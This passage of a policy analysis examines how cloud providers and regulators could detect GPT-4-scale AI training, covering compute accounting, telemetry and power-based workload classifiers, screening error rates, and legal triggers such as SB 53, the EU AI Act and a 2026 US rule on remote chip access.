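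Heim and colleagues call this kind of figure a theoretical compute budget. They would multiply it by an assumed utilisation rate, which gives an estimate that an unusually efficient developer could exceed. An empirical budget uses hardware measurements instead. If the 4,000 chips averaged less than 16% of their peak speed over the year, they performed fewer than 2e25 operations, and the provider can rule out a run at GPT-4 scale. The provider would need a count of operations to do this, because the usual "GPU utilisation" reading measures how often a chip is busy, not how much arithmetic it does.

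Network records can rule out more customers. Suppose the same 4,000 chips ran all year as 20 separate groups of 200 that never exchanged data. Each group could have performed at most 6.2e24 FLOP, less than a third of GPT-4 scale, so none could have completed a GPT-4-scale training run. The provider would also have to check traffic leaving the cluster, since the groups could have exchanged results through storage elsewhere. Providers already meter that traffic, and some charge for it.

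These checks can't prove that a large training run took place. If all 4,000 chips worked together and performed 5e25 FLOP, the customer might have trained one model, spread the compute over many projects as Stability AI did, or served a chatbot.

A low total at one provider can also mislead if the developer did the rest of the training elsewhere. Heim and colleagues therefore want providers to record how fast a customer uses compute as well as the total. A customer that used 14,600 H100s for only 20 days would stay well below 2e25 FLOP, but at that rate it could reach GPT-4 scale in 40 days.

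### What the 95% result measured

A provider can use a classifier to find out what the chips were doing. A classifier is a program that learns from labelled examples how to sort new cases. Heim and colleagues, citing Weiss and colleagues, report that classifiers reached 95% accuracy across ten types of AI model on data from a supercomputer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT).

*The MIT Supercloud Workload Classification Challenge* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2022) describes the labelled part of this data, which covers 3,430 jobs on Nvidia's V100, the generation before the A100. There are seven sensor readings for each chip, including its power draw, temperature and memory use. The researchers tested how well classifiers could identify which of 26 variants of the ten model types was running from about 60 seconds of readings. The best result was 93% accuracy, from a random forest,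 which combines the predictions of many simple decision trees. The same method reached only 82% on the first minute of each job, perhaps because most jobs begin by loading data in much the same way.

All the labelled jobs were training runs, so the classifiers learned to tell which kind of network was being trained, such as an image classifier or a language model. A provider can't use the 95% figure to judge how well they would tell whether a flagged customer is training a model or serving one. The result still shows that a few simple sensor readings carry a lot of information about the work on a chip.

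Heim and colleagues give three reasons for caution about applying such results to commercial clusters. Researchers mostly ran the jobs themselves, so the software and datasets were more uniform than those of real customers. The experiments covered few hardware setups and sizes. Even a 5% error rate may be too high if the provider reports its findings to a regulator.

### Training and inference in the 2026 experiments

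In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) read nine standard counters once a second on Nvidia chips to distinguish training from other computing. They recorded 1,404 runs on nine chip models: 867 of training, 352 of inference and 185 of other work such as scientific simulation and cryptocurrency mining. Their random forest separated training from everything else with 98.2% accuracy. It recognised 98.9% of training and wrongly labelled 3.06% of non-training work as training.

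When the researchers left one chip model out of the data the classifier learned from, it was still at least 99% accurate on that chip, which partly answers the doubt about hardware. The doubt about uniform jobs remains because the researchers again ran the jobs themselves. On ordinary workloads that were new to the classifier, its average accuracy was 97.6%, which is probably a better guide to its accuracy on a new customer's workloads.

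Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, distinguished training from other work using only the electric current flowing to a single H200. They clamped a probe around its power cables and made 930 five-second recordings while the chip ran 17 language models and 25 kinds of non-AI work. Their classifier sorted these into training, inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy, even for models it hadn't seen before.

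Training a model and running one leave different traces because training involves extra steps. In both, the chip passes data through the model, but in training it then works backwards to calculate how each parameter should change, and updates the parameters. The update depends more on memory speed than on arithmetic, and Gargiulo and Kulp found its quieter electrical pattern especially easy to recognise.

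Small scale is the main weakness of both experiments. Rahman and Tajdari used at most eight chips at once, while a GPT-4-scale run takes thousands. They argue that larger runs should be easier to spot, because the chips have to exchange data in characteristic ways. Their eight-chip tests support this, but they tested nothing close to the size of a frontier cluster.

Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, studied the power use of a whole data center. In a large training run, the chips calculate together and then slow down to exchange results, about once a second, so the building's power use rises and falls in a rhythm. Their method follows that rhythm even as it drifts. It detected at least 96% of undisguised runs from five minutes of readings, with a false-alarm rate of 1%, and needed only two readings a second.

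However, the power readings came from a simulation in which one job used 90% of the AI power. In a building shared by many customers, a provider would probably have to meter one customer's machines separately. Kimpson and colleagues also warn that other work with a similar rhythm would set off the alarm.

All three teams tested attempts to disguise training. Most attempts failed, but a few sharply reduced detection, usually when the classifier's training data included nothing like them. Disguises also tend to make training slower or less effective, so a developer needs a strong reason to use one.

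### When training includes inference

Reinforcement learning makes the distinction between training and inference less clear. When developers use it to train language models, the model writes many answers, a program or another model scores them, and the developer adjusts the parameters to make high-scoring answers more likely. Writing the answers is inference, even though its purpose is to train the model.

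If the developer generates answers on one group of chips and updates the model on another, a classifier that labels each chip separately could correctly label most of them as doing inference and still miss the training run. The provider would have to examine the groups together. Regular copying of new parameters from the second group to the first might be a clue, although a company that often updates its chatbot also sends new parameters to the chips that serve it.

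Rahman and Tajdari sort their undisguised training runs into supervised training, fine-tuning and two methods of dividing a model's training among chips. They have no category for reinforcement learning, so their accuracy figure is weak evidence of how well a classifier would handle it. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) warns more generally that training and inference may become too similar for rules to rely on the difference. In that case, a provider would have more success measuring a customer's total compute than determining whether it was used for training or inference.

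### A second test after the flag

In the invented example, a spending flag marked 100 of 1,000 customers, and 24 of those 100 were training at GPT-4 scale. Suppose the provider then gives the 100 a technical test that misses 5% of the customers training at that scale and wrongly marks 5% of the others. On average, the test would mark 22.8 of the 24 and 3.8 of the other 76. About 86% of the roughly 27 marked customers would then be training at GPT-4 scale.

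If the provider skipped the flag and ran the same test on all 1,000 customers, the test would mark 28.5 of the 30 targets but also 48.5 of the other 970 customers. Only 37% of the marked customers would be training at GPT-4 scale. The test would be just as accurate, but targets make up only 3% of all customers, compared with 24% of flagged customers.

The table also shows the result with Rahman and Tajdari's error rates. The numbers are averages, so they include fractions of customers.

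| Procedure | Customers marked | Rightly marked | Share right | Targets missed, of 30 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Spending flag only | 100 | 24 | 24% | 6 |
| Flag, then test with 5% errors | 26.6 | 22.8 | 86% | 7.2 |
| Test with 5% errors on everyone | 77 | 28.5 | 37% | 1.5 |
| Flag, then test with Rahman and Tajdari's rates | 26.1 | 23.7 | 91% | 6.3 |
| Test with Rahman and Tajdari's rates on everyone | 59.4 | 29.7 | 50% | 0.3 |

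Using the billing flag first greatly reduces wrongful suspicion, but it misses more runs. If the technical test has a 5% error rate, the two steps miss about seven of the 30 targets, six of them because their bills didn't trigger the flag. A better technical test can't find those six if the provider tests only flagged customers.

The calculation assumes that the test makes mistakes equally often among flagged customers and everyone else. This probably underestimates mistakes among flagged customers, since the 76 wrongly flagged customers all use many AI chips, and their work may look more like a large training run than the average customer's does. The published error rates also don't apply directly to customers, because Rahman and Tajdari measured them on 30-second stretches of work, and a day contains 2,880 of those. If the mistakes were spread evenly, a chatbot company would look like a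 trainer about 88 times a day, and the provider could ignore such brief alarms. If the mistakes came from a few unusual kinds of work, the test would misclassify the same customers all day.

The most doubtful assumption is that the test recognises training *at GPT-4 scale*. The 2026 classifiers were meant to detect training of any size, but companies such as Z.ai and MiniMax can pass the spending threshold largely through experiments. These often involve training smaller models, so a classifier could correctly label them as training without helping the provider identify GPT-4-scale training. If 50 of the 76 wrongly flagged customers were running such experiments and the test marked 95% of them, it would mark about 72 customers in all. Only 32% of those 72 would be correctly marked, not much better than the 24% from the bill alone.

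The provider therefore needs to combine classification with compute accounting. Classification would show which chips were training, and network records would show which of them worked together. If the provider's own software schedules the jobs, the provider can also see when each one starts and ends. It could then estimate the size of the largest single run, which the second test has to measure.

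### Checking what the customer says

Telling training from other work is much easier if the customer says what it uses the chips for. Heim and colleagues suggest that the provider first list which of its hardware setups could train a frontier model efficiently. It would then ask the customers who use them to declare their purpose, compare the declarations with the technical data, and follow up when the result is unclear.

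If a customer declares what it is running, the provider has a specific claim to test. A company that says it runs a chatbot should have plenty of internet traffic and a load that varies with demand. If a company says it is training 40 small models, the provider can check whether any group of connected chips did enough work to train a large one. A false declaration may also serve later as evidence that the customer misled the provider.

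In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) tested a more automatic version on one H200 running a small language model. He recorded the chip's current while it read prompts, generated text or sat idle, and fitted a program to recognise only those activities. Without any examples of training to learn from, the program flagged at least 99.9% of the training in later tests. It raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work, but the chip was idle for most of that time and generated text for less than half an hour, which is far too little to establish how often a busy service would set off false alarms.

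An alarm in this system means only that the work is undeclared. When the chip did non-AI work that Kimpson hadn't included, the alarm was on 99.8% of the time. When he left prompt reading out of the recordings, the program flagged all prompt reading. The recordings also have to cover several days, because with only a short recording from one day, the program rejected 29% of the same kind of work on other days.

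The method suits a company that does the same few things all year, such as running a chatbot. It would be much harder to use with a research company, whose experiments change constantly and would each need new recordings. A provider could instead ask such a company for a list of its largest runs and check the list against its own compute records.

### What each layer reveals about the customer

Billing records show the size and timing of a customer's orders, which the provider already knows. Heim and colleagues point out that privacy laws such as the EU's General Data Protection Regulation mainly protect individuals and put fewer limits on information about companies. The customer still faces a commercial risk, particularly when the provider trains competing models.

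Cluster data shows more, such as when a developer starts and stops a large run. Providers collect this data to maintain their equipment, so checking on customers is a different use of it. Heim and colleagues want providers to explain clearly in their terms of service how they will collect, store and use the data.

Rahman and Tajdari describe their chip counters as privacy-preserving because the readings don't include code, training data or model parameters. That is true, but Tang and colleagues could often identify the type of network from similar readings, and a developer may want to keep the type secret. More detailed measurements can reveal more. Gargiulo and Kulp cite earlier attacks in which researchers recovered a model's design and parameters from physical signals. A provider could limit the risk by taking readings less often and keeping only the classifier's result.

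Reading the code and data would answer most of the remaining questions, but few customers would allow it. Some newer chips, including the H100, have a protected area where a customer can run a program and prove facts about it without showing the provider anything else. In principle, a developer could use this to prove how much compute a run took. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) describes meters built into the chip for the same purpose. When Heim and colleagues wrote in 2024, nobody had fully tested such proofs in commercial use. A provider would also still have to ask whether the customer had other runs that it chose not to prove.

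## Laws that use money, operations or chip capacity as a trigger

A compute provider has little reason to check what its customers are training unless a law or its own policy gives it one. Legislators and government agencies have tried four measures for deciding whom to examine: the cost of training a model, the developer's revenue, the number of operations used in training, and the chip capacity available to a customer. Their choices show which measures they trusted enough to write into rules, but not whether any measure finds training runs, because several of the rules never took effect and the newest is only weeks old.

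| Measure | Rule | Trigger | Who must act | Status in December 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Training cost | California's SB 1047 | More than 1e26 operations, costing over $100 million | Developer; operators of large clusters | Governor vetoed it in September 2024 |
| Training cost | New York's RAISE Act, as first passed | More than 1e26 operations, costing over $100 million | Developer | Legislature replaced the test before it took effect |
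| Developer revenue | California's SB 53 | More than 1e26 operations; extra duties above $500 million in yearly revenue | Developer | In force since January 2026 |
| Developer revenue | New York's RAISE Act, final version | Same as SB 53 | Developer | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
| Operations | Executive Order 14110 | Training above 1e26 operations, or a cluster capable of 1e20 a second | Developer; cluster owner | President Trump revoked it in January 2025 |
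| Operations | EU AI Act | Training above 1e25 FLOP | Developer | In force |
| Chip capacity | US rule on remote access | Over 12 million TPP for companies from listed countries | Chip sellers; data centers outside the US | In force since 19 November 2026 |

### Training cost

SB 1047, which the California legislature passed in August 2024, came closest to making a compute bill a legal trigger. It would have required developers of covered models to write safety plans, test the models and keep the ability to shut them down. To determine whether a model had cost more than $100 million, developers would have had to use average cloud prices at the start of training, regardless of what they had paid.

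That method avoids several problems with real bills. Google and Meta would have had to value computing on their own chips at market prices, and a startup that trained on an investor's credits would have had to count the full price. Using an average price would also have treated a customer paying $2 an hour for an H100 the same as one paying $11. But the bill would have adjusted the $100 million threshold each year for consumer prices, and chip rents can move quite differently.

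SB 1047 would also have required the operator of a large compute cluster to identify a customer and assess whether it meant to train a covered model whenever the customer used enough compute to do so.

A model had to meet both conditions, so the cost test could only narrow the law's coverage. On Clark's figures, a run slightly above 1e26 FLOP on H100s would have cost about $70 million, too little for the law to apply. Including failed work would have raised the cost to about $104 million, which would have met the cost test.

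For the eight models compared earlier, the cost test would not have changed which ones were covered. Grok 4 is the only one that probably used more than 1e26 operations, and it cost far more than $100 million. Gemini 1.0 Ultra and Llama 3.1-405B also passed $100 million at cloud prices, but each used at most half of the 1e26 operations the law required. GPT-4 would have met neither condition.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. In his veto message, he objected that it covered only the largest and most expensive models, although smaller, specialised ones might be just as dangerous. This objection applies equally to thresholds based on operations and those based on dollars.

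New York's legislature nevertheless kept the $100 million test when it first passed the RAISE Act in June 2025. The act counted only the compute for the final training run, again at published cloud prices. It also covered models distilled from a frontier model (smaller models trained on the larger one's outputs) if the compute for distillation cost more than $5 million. This second test was meant to catch developers who follow frontier models cheaply, but it would have caught few of them, because a developer also had to have spent over $100 million in total on training frontier models.

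### Developer revenue

California dropped the cost test in SB 53, which Newsom signed in September 2025. Any developer that uses more than 1e26 operations to train a model must publish certain information about the model and report serious safety incidents. If the developer and its affiliates together had more than $500 million in revenue the previous year, the developer must also publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks. New York adopted the same two tests when it amended the RAISE Act. Illinois's SB 315 also uses developer revenue.

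SB 53 therefore uses revenue to sort the developers that its operations test has already identified, whereas a compute bill would be used to find training runs. A supermarket chain with $500 million in sales has no duties under the law because it hasn't trained a frontier model.

Kathy Hochul, New York's governor, presented the amended act as a way to match California's framework, not as a criticism of measuring cost. In SB 53's findings, California's legislature acknowledged that smaller companies' models might pose catastrophic risks in future and require further legislation. It evidently wanted to spare those companies the heavier duties for now. There is probably also a practical reason to use revenue, since a company's accounts already contain it, whereas the cost of training one model depends on which chip-hours belong to it and what price to use.

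A startup that had raised $2 billion from investors but sold almost nothing could train a model well above 1e26 FLOP and still avoid the heavier duties, because its revenue would be below the law's threshold. Its cloud provider would see a very large bill, so in this case a spending flag would identify the developer better than the revenue test.

### Operations

President Biden's Executive Order 14110, from October 2023, used operations and capacity as triggers. In 2024, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs US export controls, proposed a rule to put the order's reporting requirements into practice. According to Sheppard Mullin's *Commerce Takes On AI* (2024), the rule would have required US companies to report every quarter on training runs above 1e26 operations and on clusters capable of more than 1e20 operations a second, and to answer any follow-up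 questions from BIS within 30 days.

The reports would also have covered plans for the next six months, which would have avoided the wait for an invoice, at least if the developer knew its plans and reported them honestly. The proposal also used a cluster's speed "without sparsity", which excludes the doubled speeds that chipmakers advertise for some calculations.

But the thresholds were far too high to cover a run at GPT-4 scale, which takes a fifth of the threshold number of operations. Reaching 1e20 operations a second takes about 101,000 H100s calculating in 16-bit numbers, and renting them at $2 per chip-hour would cost nearly $1.8 billion a year. A developer can complete a GPT-4-scale run in 100 days on about 5,850 H100s. Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, before BIS had completed the reporting rule.

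In January 2024 the Commerce Department made a separate proposal, the nearest official counterpart to Egan and Heim's plan. It would have required US cloud providers to verify the identity of foreign customers and report when one of them trained a large AI model that could help with cyberattacks, so providers would have had to recognise training. The department had not finalised the proposal when Biden left office. The revocation removed the order behind the training reports but left in place an order from Trump's first term, on which the identity checks also rested.

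The EU set a lower threshold and has kept it. Under the AI Act, the Commission presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 1e25 FLOP. Five of the eight models compared earlier exceed that threshold, including GPT-4, while DeepSeek-V3, gpt-oss and Apertus do not. The count covers all of a model's training, whether the developer owned the chips, paid with credits or used three clouds.

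The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of passing the threshold or learning that it will. It can argue that its model doesn't pose such risks, and the Commission can also apply the stricter duties to a model below the threshold. This is close to the provisional use of compute that Heim and Koessler recommend. The main weakness is that the developer counts its own compute. If it reports nothing, the Commission has to learn of the training run in some other way.

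### Chip capacity

On 19 November 2026, BIS published an interim final rule, which takes effect before the agency has considered public comments. BIS's *Advancing national security through technology leadership and vigilant export controls* gives the purpose as preventing companies from getting around chip controls by renting in third countries. The rule therefore targets access by particular companies, whatever they do with the chips. Even so, this rule comes closest to using information that a compute provider can see, because it depends on how many chips a customer can use.

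The rule covers companies headquartered in Macau or in any of 22 countries under US arms embargoes, including China, Russia and Iran, and companies whose ultimate parent is based there. Anyone who exports or passes on advanced AI chips needs a license if they know the chips are going to a data center that provides, or will provide, more than 12 million "aggregate TPP" to or for such companies.

Total processing performance (TPP) is a chip's peak speed in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it uses. An H100 performs 989 trillion 16-bit operations a second, which gives a TPP of about 15,800. It performs twice as many 8-bit operations, so a developer can reach a FLOP threshold more cheaply by switching formats, but the chip's TPP stays the same because each number is half as long. Aggregate TPP is the total for all the chips in a group.

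National Law Review (2026) calculated how many chips of each type are needed to exceed 12 million. The table adds the cost of renting them for a year and how much training they could do at 40% utilisation using 16-bit numbers.

| Chip | Chips needed | Price per hour | Yearly bill | FLOP in a year |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| H100 | 758 | $2.00 | $13.3 million | 9.5e24 |
| H100 | 758 | $3.00 | $19.9 million | 9.5e24 |
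| B200 | 334 | $8.50 | $24.9 million | 9.5e24 |
| B300 | 223 | $7.19 | $14.0 million | 6.3e24 |

At these prices, a customer reaches the trigger with a yearly bill of roughly $13 million to $25 million, well below $70 million. With 758 H100s, the customer would need just over two years to train a model at GPT-4 scale. A set of B300s that just reaches the trigger does less computation, because National Law Review lists the B300's TPP as 54,000, while its 16-bit speed would give only 36,000. The higher figure is probably based on 4-bit numbers, which the B300 processes disproportionately fast.

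A customer that spends $70 million a year on H100s at $2 an hour rents about 4,000 of them, more than five times the trigger, so the capacity test would cover it. The test would not cover a customer paying an extreme price such as $12.29 an hour, because $70 million would then rent only about 650 H100s for a year, which is below the trigger.

The low threshold matters more for models like DeepSeek-V3, which a $70 million flag could not detect. DeepSeek's 2,048 H800s, which have the same peak speed as H100s, come to about 2.7 times the threshold. If DeepSeek had rented those chips in Malaysia, the data center would have needed a license under the new rule. But DeepSeek could have stayed just under the threshold with 757 chips, which would have finished V3's main run of 2.664 million chip-hours in about five months.

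As the law firms describe it, the trigger depends on how much computing power a data center provides, with no minimum length of rental. A company could cross it by renting 758 H100s for a week, at a cost of about $255,000, so a brief experiment could need the same license as a year of training. The words "will provide" also allow the trigger to apply before the customer has used a chip, well before any bill.

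Chip rents don't affect TPP, so BIS doesn't have to choose between price indices that disagree. It would still have to revise the threshold as training becomes more efficient.

### Customers in several places or under several names

The rule adds up capacity across "linked" data centers, which Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026) describes as facilities that can share resources, balance workloads and replicate data over a physical or digital network. If a company rented 500 H100s in each of three buildings that the operator ran this way, the buildings would count as one and the total would exceed 12 million TPP, even though each building alone would stay below it.

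This reduces the number of customers missed within one provider's network, but probably not across the market. Two unconnected clouds could each rent 700 H100s to the same Chinese company without either reaching the trigger. The company would find it hard to split a single large training run between the two clouds, but not to split experiments or inference.

The AI Diffusion Rule, a broader set of export controls from January 2025, let a recipient receive up to 26.9 million TPP of chips a year under a license exception. It counted shipments from all exporters together, so a buyer could not have avoided the limit by spreading orders among suppliers. The limit applied to shipped chips but not to rented ones. BIS announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the Diffusion Rule, and the November rule formally ended it.

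Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer also found it unclear whether an operator must count separate restricted customers' chips together. Suppose 20 small Chinese companies each rent 40 H100s from the same data center. If the operator adds them up, the total of 800 chips crosses the trigger, although none of the companies could train a large model in a reasonable time. If it counts each customer separately, none of them crosses the trigger, but neither do two affiliates with 700 chips each, unless the operator knows they are affiliated.

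The rule classifies an affiliate by where its ultimate parent is headquartered, so a Singapore subsidiary of a Chinese parent counts as Chinese. BIS had already taken this position on chip sales, as CM Trade Law's *BIS confirms advanced chip license requirements extend to D:5 and Macau-headquartered entities* (2026) reported. The new checks also cover direct and indirect control. According to National Law Review, BIS added this to stop companies from avoiding the rule through restructurings or spinoffs.

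According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, the rule also covers a data center that rents to an unrestricted company if that company trains a model for a restricted one, takes part in the training, or merely provides models to the restricted company. It can therefore apply when a restricted company uses a reseller, a case that a spending flag can miss. It also covers inference, so a data center may need a license to serve a Singapore firm that runs a chatbot for a Chinese bank, even though neither company trains anything.

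That would be a false positive for a test meant to find GPT-4-scale training, but BIS wouldn't regard it as one, since a company that can't legally buy the chips is benefiting from them.

The rule also covers changes of use. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that chips already in a foreign data center can need a new authorisation if the operator starts providing restricted access. A customer that grows through many small orders will therefore eventually reach the trigger without signing a large contract. A seller that delivers chips without a license must warn the data center about this requirement at delivery.

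### The exemption for recommendation systems

The rule exempts a data center that provides computing power only for a "commercial recommender system", which removes one likely source of false positives. According to Legal 500's *Commerce Targets Remote Access To Advanced Chips* (2026), such a system must exist exclusively to rank, filter or suggest products, services or content, and it can't generate new text, images or software or contain a model that does.

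Anyone who uses the exemption must report to BIS the name of the restricted company, the aggregate TPP and the checks they made. This gives BIS a list of large customers that claim to be doing harmless work, but someone still has to verify the claim. A retailer that ranks products by day and trains a language model on the same chips at night would lose the exemption, but its yearly bill would look the same as if it had only ranked products.

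The exemption is also narrow. It wouldn't cover a recommender that writes its own product descriptions, or a company that uses the chips for weather forecasting or image recognition. Such customers can apply for a license, which BIS considers case by case, but the trigger applies to them just as it does to a developer.

### What the seller has to know

The license requirement depends on knowledge, which in export law includes awareness of a high probability of a prohibited use, as Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) points out. A seller can't protect itself by not asking, because BIS expects it to obtain the data center's checks on its customers, including who owns and controls them, and to be able to produce those checks. If the data center refuses or can't supply enough information, the seller is presumed under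 the rule to know of a prohibited use unless the seller resolves the doubt first.

This is much stronger than a spending flag, which gives the provider a reason to ask but has no consequence if the customer refuses to answer. Fewer customers should go unnoticed because nobody checked. But it could also stop sales to innocent data centers. An operator that rents to a reseller may have no contractual right to know who the final users are, and Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer warns that existing contracts may not provide the necessary information.

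Data centers that already serve restricted companies have a 90-day transition. To keep providing a "significant volume" of compute, they must have a license by 17 February 2027. Applying by then isn't enough, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer. The rule doesn't define "significant volume", but in *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), WilmerHale says it thinks BIS probably means the 12 million threshold. The deadline prevents old contracts from being exempt permanently, but an operator whose license is late may have to stop serving a lawful customer.

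BIS also claims that part of the prohibition is not new. In 2023 it required a license to export advanced chips "for an entity" based in a listed country. According to the new rule's preamble, quoted in Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), that wording covers a data center whose main remote user is such an entity, meaning one with more than 50% of the total compute. This older test can apply far below the new trigger of 12 million TPP. A Chinese company that rents 300 of the 500 H100s in a small data center has 60% of the compute but only 4.7 million TPP. If it instead rented 4,000 of the 10,000 H100s in a larger data center, it would be far above 12 million TPP, but the older test would not apply because it would have only 40% of the compute.

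### The department's reasons and the objections

The Commerce Department argues that controls on selling chips achieve little if the same companies can rent them. NPR's *U.S. tightens controls on remote access to AI technology amid Nvidia fallout* (2026) reports a BIS statement that advances in cloud computing have made renting them easier. Singh's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips* cites an estimate by the Institute for Progress, a US think tank, that remote access could account for a quarter of China's AI computing capacity by the end of 2026 and a third a year later. If these projections are even roughly right, the gap in the controls was large.

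The argument supports restricting remote access in general, but not the specific threshold of 12 million. WilmerHale calls that threshold notably low and expects it to affect more companies than the Diffusion Rule's allowance, which was more than twice as large.

In April 2025, the Semiconductor Industry Association (SIA, 2025) complained to BIS that the Diffusion Rule controlled a vast array of mainstream products "regardless of use case or cluster size", although BIS had claimed to address only the starkest risks. The November rule partly meets this objection, because its main test sets a minimum size and applies only to data centers that serve restricted companies. It still doesn't distinguish between uses, except for recommendation systems.

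Lawyers who advise the industry have raised other problems. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer expects the data center control to be burdensome, since operators will need a reliable way to measure TPP across all their customers. National Law Review sharply criticizes BIS's claim that renting has been prohibited since 2023, because companies had reason to believe it was legal.

WilmerHale questions whether BIS has the authority for all of the rule. BIS had earlier advised that providing computing capacity was a service outside the export regulations, because the provider sends the user no goods, software or technology. It had also supported the Remote Access Security Act, a bill that would give it power over such access. The House of Representatives passed the bill, according to ETV Bharat's *Trump Administration Moves To Block China From Indirect Access* (2026), but it has not become law. If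 a court decided that BIS needed that power first, the rules on renting computing capacity might not remain in force, though chip sales would still be controlled.

It is too early to know what the rule will detect. The investigation of the Singapore data center company Megaspeed, the best-known suspected case, began with chip shipments, not with a customer's compute bill or aggregate TPP. The Commerce and Justice Departments said that Commerce began investigating in 2024 after monitoring for suspicious shipments, then asked Nvidia for its sales records and inspected the site. Megaspeed says its business is lawful.

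The rule would also cover very few of the developers that a $70 million flag is meant to identify. Of the sixteen models estimated to be at or above GPT-4 scale by mid-2025, only two came from Chinese developers, Z.ai and ByteDance. The rule would cover those two only if they rented chips abroad. National Law Review notes that the rule's text doesn't reach data centers inside the United States, because the chips in them haven't been exported. A Chinese company would therefore trigger the new control by renting 758 H100s in Malaysia but not by renting 4,000 in Texas. The 2024 proposal for US cloud providers would have required an identity check for the Texas rental.
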